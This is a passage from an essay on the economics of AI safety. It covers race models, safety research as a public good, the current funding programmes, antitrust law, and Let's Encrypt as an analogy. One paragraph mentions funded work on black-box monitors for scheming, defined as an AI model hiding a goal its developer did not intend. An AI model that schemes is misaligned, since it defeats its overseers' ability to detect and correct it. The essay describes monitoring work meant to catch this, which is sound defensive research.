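When both developers have the technique, each uses about 23% less computing for safety and about 51% more for performance. Competition between them eliminates roughly two-fifths of the possible safety gain. Sharing the technique is still better than keeping it within one firm, at least with these numbers and equally strong developers.

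### Helping the leader or the laggard

Jensen and colleagues also asked what happens when one developer turns computing into performance twice as efficiently as the other, and a government or supplier halves the price of computing for one of them.

If either developer can cause a disaster and *θ* is low, helping the laggard is safer. Both developers are willing to invest in safety, but a wider gap would push the laggard to cut corners. If *θ* is fairly high, helping the leader is safer because it eases the competitive pressure on the leader, while helping the laggard makes the race closer. At the highest values of *θ* in the paper's example, it is safest to help neither. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the leader is safer whenever *θ* is above −1, which includes every case where safety gets harder as performance improves.

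A small advantage for one developer can be worse for safety than none. Jensen's summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, explains that a developer just behind the leader may find it worthwhile to sacrifice safety to catch up. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk arbitrarily low, because its rivals practically stop competing. This result assumes a fixed prize for winning, so the favored developer gains nothing from improving performance further.

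Helping the more careful developer is not always safer than helping its rival, either. The rival may take more extra risks to keep up than the careful developer would have taken if the rival had received the help. When only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the careful developer is reliably better only if its rival thinks safety takes almost no effort.

These results come from solving the model numerically at selected values, not from proofs. The model does not allow firms to enter or leave, so it can describe a technique that brings an existing laggard closer to the leader, but not one that brings in a third competitor. The subsidies also lower the price of all computing, which a developer can spend on performance. Jensen's summary suggests that discounts for firms that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than these subsidies. A free safety classifier is closer to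 that kind of help, although it also frees some money for performance.

### When new rivals join the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of the pool into speed, and the risk of disaster when AGI arrives goes up.

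They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms race anyway. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, more resources can make AGI safer because firms can afford both speed and safety. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, this supports limiting the number of competitors and then helping those that remain. A cheaper safety technique also leaves firms with more to spend, so it might reduce risk in a concentrated market and do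 less good, or even harm, in a crowded one. But the comparison with extra resources is loose, because the technique also makes safety cheaper relative to speed.

One of the three had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about numbers. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that a disaster happens if the least restrained developer crosses an unknown limit. A developer that is more careful than its rivals then gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all of them settle on the same level of restraint. The pressure to loosen it is proportional to

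$$\frac{N-1}{N(N+\pi)}$$

where *N* is the number of developers and *π* is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe. If *π* is 0.5, the pressure is 5% lower with three developers than with two, and 17% lower with four, because a small lead is less likely to decide a crowded contest. If *π* is greater than 1, however, a third developer increases the pressure. Polborn's result that two rivals are the worst number therefore depends on the prize being small compared with the loss.

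Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a race between laboratories that each have their own growing supply of computing power. He follows them from the point when AI automates the engineering of machine learning to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field:

| Laboratories racing | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
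|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 75% comes from another group's scenario rather than a measurement, so the direction of the results matters more than their size. Gan also assumes here that adding a laboratory doesn't directly add danger if everyone keeps the same pace. When he instead gives each laboratory its own fixed amount of danger, laboratories may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

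In Gan's model, if safety research becomes 25% more productive and three laboratories keep their old pace, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories speed up in response, so it falls only to 66%. At the higher levels of productivity Gan tested, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. This loss is smaller than in the worked example from the Jensen model, and in both cases the better technique still makes everyone safer.

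### When rivals hold back

Closely matched AI developers may pause instead of racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose systems become dangerous once the more capable one passes a safety threshold that rises steadily. A disaster would end both firms' profits, so each has a reason to wait. If one leads, it may pause while the other catches up. If they are level and not too far above the threshold, both may pause until safety research catches up.

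The firms race when the danger is low, but racing is no longer a stable outcome when the danger is high. In between, either racing or restraint can persist. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, but racing remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. A small gap is therefore less dangerous when firms can see each other's progress.

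Better testing also has a mixed effect. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms choose between releasing a product now and testing it for another period. Even if tests are perfect, both may release too early because the first to market keeps more customers. If tests are poor, a firm may instead wait too long, hoping to learn from its rival's release. As tests improve, either problem can become more or less common. Choi and colleagues also find that early release is more likely when the firms' technologies tend to be safe or unsafe together, which could happen if both rely on the same tools.

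### A weak rule for firms that build on other models

Many entrants adapt a large developer's model instead of racing against that developer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this relationship. A general developer invests in safety first, a specialist adds more, and they share revenue that increases with the safety of the finished product. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

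Suppose they split revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. A regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, which seems harmless because it already does. But the general developer can now invest nothing, knowing that the specialist will do all the work to reach 0.49 rather than leave the market. The product becomes slightly less safe, and the specialist's profit falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005:

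| Rule | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Base model must reach 0.5 and the product 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rule for both firms raises safety and both firms' profits because neither can leave the work to the other. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the two share revenue and costs have this form, some weak rule for specialists alone will backfire. A cheaper technique for specialists doesn't remove the problem, because it lets them reach the required level profitably from a less safe starting point, so the general developer may need to contribute even less. The technique can therefore lower an entrant's cost per unit of safety work but leave it with a larger share of that work.

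### Why the models disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about resources and about whose mistakes matter.

| Model | Firms and resources | Source of danger | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Fixed set of firms, each buying computing | Any developer, or only the winner | Close rivals are usually less safe |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More firms share a fixed pool | Too little safety when AGI arrives | More firms increase the risk |
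| Polborn | No direct cost of restraint | The least restrained developer | Two firms are worst if the prize is small |
| Gan | Each laboratory has its own computing | Any laboratory | More laboratories increase the risk |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | The leader gets too far ahead of safety | Racing or mutual restraint |
| Laufer and colleagues | One developer and the specialists it supplies | No disaster, only a less safe product | No competing developers |

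Assuming a fixed pool is reasonable for scarce chips and experienced researchers, but not for money, since a promising entrant attracts new investors. In the models of racing, every competitor is also a serious contender. A start-up that sells a tutoring app built on a rented model is not trying to reach AGI first, so making its safety work cheaper should hardly affect the race. Doing the same for a well-funded laboratory a few months behind the leaders could affect it a great deal.

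None of these models directly tests both who gains from cheaper safety techniques and whether disasters become less likely. Jagadeesan and colleagues, for example, estimate how much data an entrant needs but don't model catastrophe. The models fairly consistently show that better safety techniques reduce risk when competing developers use them, but by less than they could without a race.

### When only careful firms use a technique

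On a more pessimistic argument, safety research can raise total risk even if every technique works. The argument has four premises. Firms with more capable models improve them faster. Firms with high safety standards develop more slowly. Less careful firms are more likely to cause a disaster. Without enforcement, mainly the careful firms adopt new safeguards. If all four are true, safety research slows the careful firms, investors move to their rivals, and a less careful firm ends up in the lead than would have otherwise.

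An example shows when this could happen. A careful and a reckless firm have equal chances of winning a race, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The probability is 10% if the careful firm wins and 50% if the reckless one does, so the total risk is 30%. A new safeguard halves the careful firm's risk to 5% but slows it down, and its chance of winning drops to 40%. The total risk becomes

$$0.4 \times 5\% + 0.6 \times 50\% = 32\%$$

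The safeguard works, but the total risk of disaster rises slightly. The risk falls instead if the careful firm's chance of winning stays above about 44%, or if either firm can cause a disaster even when it loses. In the second case, the safeguard cuts the total risk from 55% to 52.5%.

The premise that careful firms slow down is much weaker for research that lowers costs, because a cheaper way to run an existing test saves time, whereas a new testing requirement adds work. In the worked example from the Jensen model, only one firm had the better technique. Its chance of winning rose from 50% to 54%, and the risk of disaster fell. If careful firms are the main users of cheaper safeguards, they also get most of the savings. The argument therefore applies best to research that persuades careful firms to add expensive safeguards.

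Whether firms will adopt cheaper safety techniques is also uncertain. Some reckless firms will ignore even a free tool, but developers' safety practices vary for reasons other than cost, and some developers improve theirs under outside pressure. Every firm has a commercial reason to use techniques that also make its product more reliable.

Rivals may also slow down in response to a careful firm. In Gan's calculation, when one of three laboratories cuts capability research almost to zero, the others reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect a credible promise of caution to slow competitors. But Gan finds that rivals can respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize for winning is small compared with what each firm stands to lose. He also assumes that every laboratory's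 computing power grows at the same rate, however slowly it develops AI. This rules out the possibility that a careful laboratory loses its investors, which the pessimistic argument depends on.

The usual remedy for uneven adoption is to make all leading developers meet the same standard. Gan estimates that if all three laboratories had to slow down as much as the careful one, the probability of catastrophe would be about 6%. If only one laboratory slowed down, it would achieve only 27% of the reduction in risk that all three would achieve together.

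## Whether cost-lowering research should be a public good

A common safety standard is easier to justify if small developers can afford to meet it. Governments, charities and the large labs could help by funding research that makes safety cheaper and giving the results away. Supporters of this idea often call safety research a public good, but only part of what safety researchers produce fits economists' narrow definition of that term.

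### Which outputs qualify

A public good is one that a firm can use without leaving less for others, and from which firms that haven't paid can't easily be excluded. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate and disease eradication as examples. Ocean fish are a common good, because anyone can catch them but each catch leaves fewer. A satellite network is a club good, because another subscriber takes nothing from the rest but the operator can shut out people who don't pay. Oil is a private good, because using it leaves less and its owner can refuse to share it.

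| Output of safety work | Does one firm's use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep others out? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | No | No | Public |
| Classifier or test software that anyone may download | No | No | Public |
| Secret method | No | Yes | Club |
| Private traffic data | No | Yes | Club |
| Free place in the queue at an open testing centre | Yes | No | Common |
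| A testing team's time | Yes | Yes | Private |

A developer could give every competitor a copy of its traffic data without losing any of it, but it can also refuse, and its users' privacy is a good reason to. A testing team can't spend the same week on two firms' models, so even if a government offers the service free, someone has to decide which firm goes first.

Knowledge is unusual because its owner can change what type of good it is. A method is a club good while a firm keeps it secret and becomes a public good once the firm publishes it, after which the firm can't make it secret again. The practical question is therefore whether someone should fund research into cheaper techniques on the condition that everyone can use them.

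A lower risk of disaster is also a public good, because it protects people who have never used an AI system. But a company that keeps a technique secret can lower that risk for everyone while keeping the savings for itself. There may be a strong case for funding safety research even where it doesn't help new entrants.

### The argument for public provision

As it applies to competition, the argument has five premises:

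1. Once someone has developed a cheaper technique, others can use it at little extra cost.
2. Firms left to themselves develop too few of these techniques, or keep them private.
3. Savings that stay private widen the gap between incumbents and entrants.
4. Public provision brings the savings to entrants.
5. Wider access is worth its price, including any new risks.

Another developer can copy a technique at little extra cost, but using it is often expensive because some techniques require substantial resources to adopt. Research funders can respond by paying for finished tools as well as papers.

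Keeping savings private doesn't always leave a wider gap than publishing them would. In the first invented example, publishing a method that was costly to adopt left the gap as wide as keeping it secret did. Methods also tend not to stay secret, and Google and OpenAI soon had probes like Anthropic's. Secrecy widens the gap most reliably when competitors can't rebuild something from a description, as with collections of successful attacks.

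### Whether firms do too little on their own

Suppose a technique costs *C* a year to develop and saves firm *i* an amount *b<sub>i</sub>*. Society gains from the research if

$$\sum_i b_i > C$$

but a firm acting alone will pay for it only if its own *b<sub>i</sub>* is larger than *C*. Blomquist and colleagues add that each firm may hold back in the hope that another will pay, which economists call free-riding. They also describe an exception, the "privileged group", whose members have enough to gain that they provide the good whatever others do.

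An incumbent's position depends on which cost the research would lower. Suppose a market has one incumbent with revenue of $10bn and 100 entrants with $50m each, and two research projects would each cost $2.5m a year. One improves classifiers and saves every firm 0.02% of its revenue. The other produces a testing tool that saves every firm $30,000.

| | Better classifiers | Testing tool |
|---|---|---|
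| Incumbent's yearly saving | $2m | $30,000 |
| Each entrant's yearly saving | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| All firms together | $3m | $3.03m |
| Entrants' share of the total | 33% | 99% |

No single firm would pay for either project, although each is worth more than it costs. If each cost only $1.5m, the incumbent would pay for the classifier project, so a public grant would just save it the money, but still no firm would pay for the testing tool. On these numbers, firms most neglect research that lowers fixed costs, which is also the kind that narrows the gap.

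Large labs already give away a great deal without a subsidy, including testing tools. Anthropic released Petri and published most of its classifier design, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard. Companies gain reputation, influence over standards and sometimes an advantage over a particular rival from these releases. The table leaves out these benefits. But companies choose what to release according to what they gain. They have mostly published methods and software, and have kept their attack data and strongest automated testers private.

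Public money may also replace private money. OpenAI gave $7.5m to the Alignment Project, an international research fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Advancing independent research AI alignment*, OpenAI explained that no single organization can make advanced AI safe for everyone. OpenAI had earlier run its own grants and expected recipients to make their results public. If it would otherwise have spent the $7.5m on more of those grants, the gift moved research from one programme to another without adding any.

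A grant can be worthwhile even if it funds research a lab would have done anyway. If the lab would have kept the results secret, a grant that requires publication can turn a club good into a public one. Funders who want to help entrants should therefore care about a grant's terms as much as its size.

### Whether free research reaches entrants

Incumbents are better able than start-ups to make use of outside research, and they save more from any technique that lowers per-use costs. The public could therefore end up paying for research that mainly benefits the richest firms, which is the strongest objection to funding it as a way of helping entrants.

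A funder can respond by supporting shared maintenance, as the testing tool shows. Suppose each firm has to spend $20,000 a year to adapt and update the tool. The net saving for all 101 firms then falls from $3.03m to about $1m, and the research is no longer worth its $2.5m. If one maintainer, paid $200,000 a year, does most of this work, and each firm spends only $2,000 on the rest, the firms avoid about $1.8m of duplicated effort. Their net saving, after paying the maintainer, is about $2.6m, and the research is worth funding again.

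Funders can also choose projects that suit small firms. Thinking Machines, a start-up that trains its own models, judges proposals for its *Safety Research Grants* partly on how easily others can implement a method and apply it in different settings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has supported Apollo Research's work on "black box" monitors for scheming, the hidden pursuit of a goal the developer did not intend. These monitors don't need access to a model's internal activations, so a firm that rents another company's model could use one.

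### Shared capabilities and help for attackers

Some safety research makes models more capable, so giving it away also spreads capability. Blomquist and colleagues call this entanglement and say it works in both directions, since some safety measures need advanced models. One Alignment Project grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who study optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. They want to make the results of training more predictable, and will also test whether a technical change to the model speeds up training and improves performance, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

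If research that lowers safety costs also makes AI more capable, entrants would gain on both counts, but so would every competitor in a race, and some of the race models imply that faster progress for everyone raises the risk. This objection to public funding is weaker for probes, test software and better classifiers, which do little to make AI more capable. It also matters less where firms already have a strong commercial reason to do the same research, because the market would soon have produced most of the same capability anyway.

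Openness can also help attackers, as David Krueger warned about gpt-oss-safeguard. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum has experts review all its material on AI and cyber threats before publication, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream*. But the danger varies greatly with what is published. A description of how to train a classifier helps an attacker much less than a list of attacks that currently work.

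A club with open admission would suit attack collections and strong automated testers better than publication would. Any developer that met security conditions could join, regardless of size or whether it competed with the members. Excluding a firm because it can't protect dangerous material is easier to defend than excluding it because it can't afford a fee. A firm with no security staff might fail the conditions, but a public fund could pay part of the cost of meeting them.

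### Forms of provision

Grants are only one way to provide a public good. Each form removes a different obstacle and leaves others in place:

| Form | Obstacle it removes | What the entrant still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | No firm gains enough to pay for the research | A working version for its own product |
| Maintained tools | Building and updating the software | Staff to interpret the results |
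| Shared testing and data | Too few testers and too little experience | A guaranteed place, because capacity is limited |
| Patent pledges and licences | No legal right to use the method | Unwritten know-how |
| Antitrust exemptions | Fear of being sued for cooperating | Any right to join or see the results |

Patent pledges are probably the least urgent measure, because patents on safety methods stop few entrants. The timing of a pledge also matters, as SawStop showed when it offered to release a patent only after a mandate took effect. A funder can avoid this problem by settling the licence before the research begins.

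Shared testing is harder to expand than the forms that rely on copying. A team that needs two weeks per model can test about 25 models a year, however many developers apply. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes the public bodies that test advanced models as small teams that need outside expertise to do even their basic work. It made five grants in the first half of 2026 to help fill such gaps. If those bodies struggle to test the leading models, they are unlikely to have much time for entrants with less capable ones.

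### What the current funds pay for

The Alignment Project is the larger of two prominent joint funds. It began in July 2025 with about £15m and offered grants of £50,000 to £1m. DIGIT reported that the project would also provide up to £5m in cloud computing credits. By February 2026, new partners including OpenAI and Microsoft had brought the total to £27m, or roughly $36m. AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. The grant recipients came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

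The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is smaller. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* reports that the fund has received more than $10m since October 2023 from the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropists. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that shared over $5m in December 2025.

| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund |
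|---|---|---|
| Total funding | £27m (about $36m) | over $10m |
| Latest awards | 60 projects, February 2026 | 11 projects, over $5m, December 2025 |
| Proposals | over 800 | over 100 |
| Main subject | How to make AI follow human intent | Tests, benchmarks and monitors |
| Next step | No similar programme likely in 2026 | Remaining money for narrow, urgent projects |

Together the two funds hold about $46m, less than the $50m assumed earlier for a single training run like the one that produced OpenAI's automated tester. They are too small to replace much of the large labs' own safety spending, and they could change safety costs across the industry only if a few projects do very well.

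Their subjects matter more for entrants. Much of the Alignment Project's money funds research on basic questions. One team of economists is studying how to design rules and incentives around AI systems, and LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that checks its own hypotheses. This research may eventually make advanced AI much safer, but a firm with $50m in revenue can't use it to reduce next year's testing costs.

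The AI Safety Fund addresses such practical needs more directly, because new tests lower a fixed cost if small firms can run them. Its first round paid for evaluations, red-teaming and benchmarks, but only for models already in use, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Tests designed around the leading companies' models may need changes before an entrant can use them. Neither fund's announcements include an estimate of how much any project will save a developer.

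The Alignment Project's terms give weak guarantees of public access. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), recipients own the inventions they make with the funding, while the Project gets a royalty-free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. AISI could in principle use that licence to let small developers use a patented method. But the document leaves restrictions on publication to case-by-case decisions, and when someone asked how the Project would make its results accessible to the public, AISI named no specific measures. Companies that take part can receive venture capital in exchange for shares, and their investors may prefer to keep a valuable technique private.

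The Project's rules also suit discovery better than maintenance. The Project recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, and it won't pay for equipment that will mainly be useful after a project ends. It normally pays monthly in arrears, which is harder for a small team with no reserves than for a university.

Continuity is another problem. In February 2026, AISI expected to open a second round that summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* later announced that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It still planned other academic grants. *Scaling Trust*, a programme from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has a separate track for open-source tools, which prioritises software that coordinates AI agents. That is nearer to what entrants need, but it leaves open who will maintain the tools once they are built.

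### Antitrust law and the Banks-Schiff bill

Large labs could also pool their research, but American antitrust law makes them wary of cooperating with competitors. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal and judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

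In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that much joint safety research would probably survive this test, but that fear of an investigation can still deter companies. An existing statute entitles qualifying research ventures to a rule-of-reason analysis and limits the damages they might have to pay. It does not cover agreements to restrict output, which could include a joint pause in development. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They were working on new ones by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

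A lab can publish a cheaper technique without any agreement with a competitor, so antitrust law is hardly an obstacle to that kind of public good. The law matters more for joint testing, private exchanges of attack data and agreed delays.

The proposed law is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks introduced on July 23. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee as S. 5105, according to PolicySoup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing of artificial intelligence* (2026). The bill would exempt organizations from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance about serious AI security risks, or when they agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI. Before a joint delay, they would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing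 the risk and the restriction.

Under the bill, "assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, so an incumbent could lend testers or computing power to a small developer. This might help the developer more than another published paper would. The bill sets no minimum size for participants, so entrants could use it as freely as incumbents.

Several clauses make it less useful for lowering costs:

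- It covers severe risks such as weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft of models and loss of human control. Tools for catching fake reviews or bad legal advice would normally fall outside it.
- Security must be the "exclusive purpose", with at most an insubstantial part of the activity serving any other. Two labs that shared a classifier mainly to save money might not qualify.
- The exemption for exchanging information does not permit exchanges of price or cost information. Labs could share a cheaper design, but would have no protection if they compared what their own systems cost to run.
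- A recipient must limit other uses of what it receives. A start-up could not freely use shared data to improve its product.

The bill contains some protection against abuse. A company that relies on the exemption has to prove that it acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop cooperation that is likely to increase the covered risks overall.

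But the clause that rules out boycotts, price-fixing and dividing up markets refers only to exchanges of information and assistance, not to joint delays, which may be more dangerous to competitors. The notices of those delays would also stay secret, so an entrant might never learn that its larger rivals had agreed to a delay.

The sponsors presented the bill chiefly as a defence against foreign attempts to copy American models. The headline of the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Cooperation under the bill could therefore raise the cost of catching up for Chinese entrants. Training on an incumbent's outputs would bring an American start-up under the bill only if the copying created one of the severe risks.

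### The dispute over an exemption

*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill as a way to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work. Senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

The companies' wish to coordinate a slowdown made the subject much more contentious. In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For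 Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the exemption request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao call it "a ruse" (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).

Other lawyers think the companies need no new federal law. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* points to several existing routes for joint safety work. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state government could authorize it. Federal antitrust law generally doesn't reach conduct that a state clearly permits and actively supervises.

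In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI. According to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

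These objections apply far more to agreements to hold back products than to the exchange of safety techniques. Congress could protect technical exchange and leave joint delays to ordinary law or to a regulator. That would give up a possible benefit, since some of the race models suggest that closely matched developers are safer when they can pause together.

### Whether the labs share their results with outsiders

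The Frontier Model Forum already runs the kind of exchange that the bill would protect. Its members have confidentially shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to its *Progress Update*. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". Small developers would therefore probably have to wait, and firms that build products on rented models might never take part.

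Outsiders do get some of the results. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that the Forum publishes information about risks and safety practices on its website and runs a separate private channel for vulnerabilities and threats. The Forum has used this channel to write guidance on prompts that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes, and hopes to release more about that work. New entrants can learn good practice from such documents, but they don't receive the attacks they would need to test their own models.

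Private sharing can widen the gap even while it makes the members' products safer. In the earlier learning-curve example, the incumbent had 64 units of experience and the entrant had one, so the entrant's unit cost was 3.8 times as high. If four such incumbents pooled all their experience and none of it overlapped, each would have 256 units, and the entrant's unit cost would be about six times theirs. If the entrant also received a quarter of the pooled experience, its unit cost would fall to about 1.6 times theirs.

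The Senate bill permits wider sharing but doesn't require participants to publish their results or admit smaller firms. Congress could make the exemption conditional on both, with a delay or security check for dangerous material. The labs might share less with each other if they also had to help competitors, but the example suggests that passing on even part of the pool would help an entrant a lot.

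### Let's Encrypt

Web encryption is a useful test of what free provision can achieve. To offer ordinary visitors an encrypted connection, a website needs a certificate, a small file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right domain. In the early 2010s, site owners usually bought certificates, often for tens of dollars a year, and installed and renewed them by hand. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that gives certificates away, opened to the public in December 2015.

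Let's Encrypt also automated obtaining and renewing certificates. Software on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt responds with a task, such as placing a particular file at the site's address. Once it finds the file, it issues a certificate that lasts 90 days, which the software later renews automatically. A few companies had already offered free certificates, so the automation probably mattered at least as much as the price.

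Firefox users loaded about 40% of web pages over encrypted connections when Let's Encrypt opened, and 77% by the end of 2018. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), who helped build the service, report in *Let's Encrypt* that it had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names by January 2019. At that point, it had more valid certificates in use than all other browser-trusted issuers combined.

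Small websites benefited most from free encryption certificates, since many of the largest sites already used encryption. Hosting companies such as WordPress.com often obtained the certificates for small sites, so the owners didn't have to do anything. Companies that rent out AI models can spread a free safety technique in the same way, by applying it for their customers.

The service was cheap to run, with a 2019 budget of about $3.6m for roughly 150 million websites, or about 2.4 cents per site. Its sponsors included Mozilla, Cisco, Akamai, Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, most of which gained from a more secure web and had little to lose from cheaper certificates. The service still needed an incumbent's help to enter the market. IdenTrust, an established certificate company, vouched for it so that browsers would accept its certificates from the start.

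Let's Encrypt was only partly responsible for the rise in encryption. Google had favoured encrypted sites in its search results since 2014, and from July 2018 its Chrome browser marked every unencrypted page as "not secure". Free certificates made this pressure easier to justify, because even a hobbyist could comply. The required standard rose without adding much to small sites' costs.

Few AI safety products are as uniform as a website certificate. Every website can use the same kind of certificate, and a computer can check within seconds whether the applicant controls the domain. A safety technique has to suit a particular model and product, testing it may take weeks, and attackers adapt to it. No company can warn every user away from an AI product that lacks basic safeguards, as browser makers can for websites without certificates, although app stores and cloud providers have some similar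 influence.

A website certificate shows only that a visitor has reached the domain in the address bar, and criminals can get certificates for their own fraudulent sites. A free badge for AI products that run a standard classifier would have the same weakness, because customers might take it as proof that the whole product was safe.

Running costs are the largest difference. At the rate assumed earlier, checking all of the entrant's queries with a reasoning classifier would cost about $1.8m a year. A free service for 100 such firms would need more than $180m a year, about fifty times the 2019 budget of Let's Encrypt. Even if a small classifier screened the queries first, the service would cost about $18m. A charity or government could much more easily pay to develop and maintain the classifier, and leave each firm to run its own copy.
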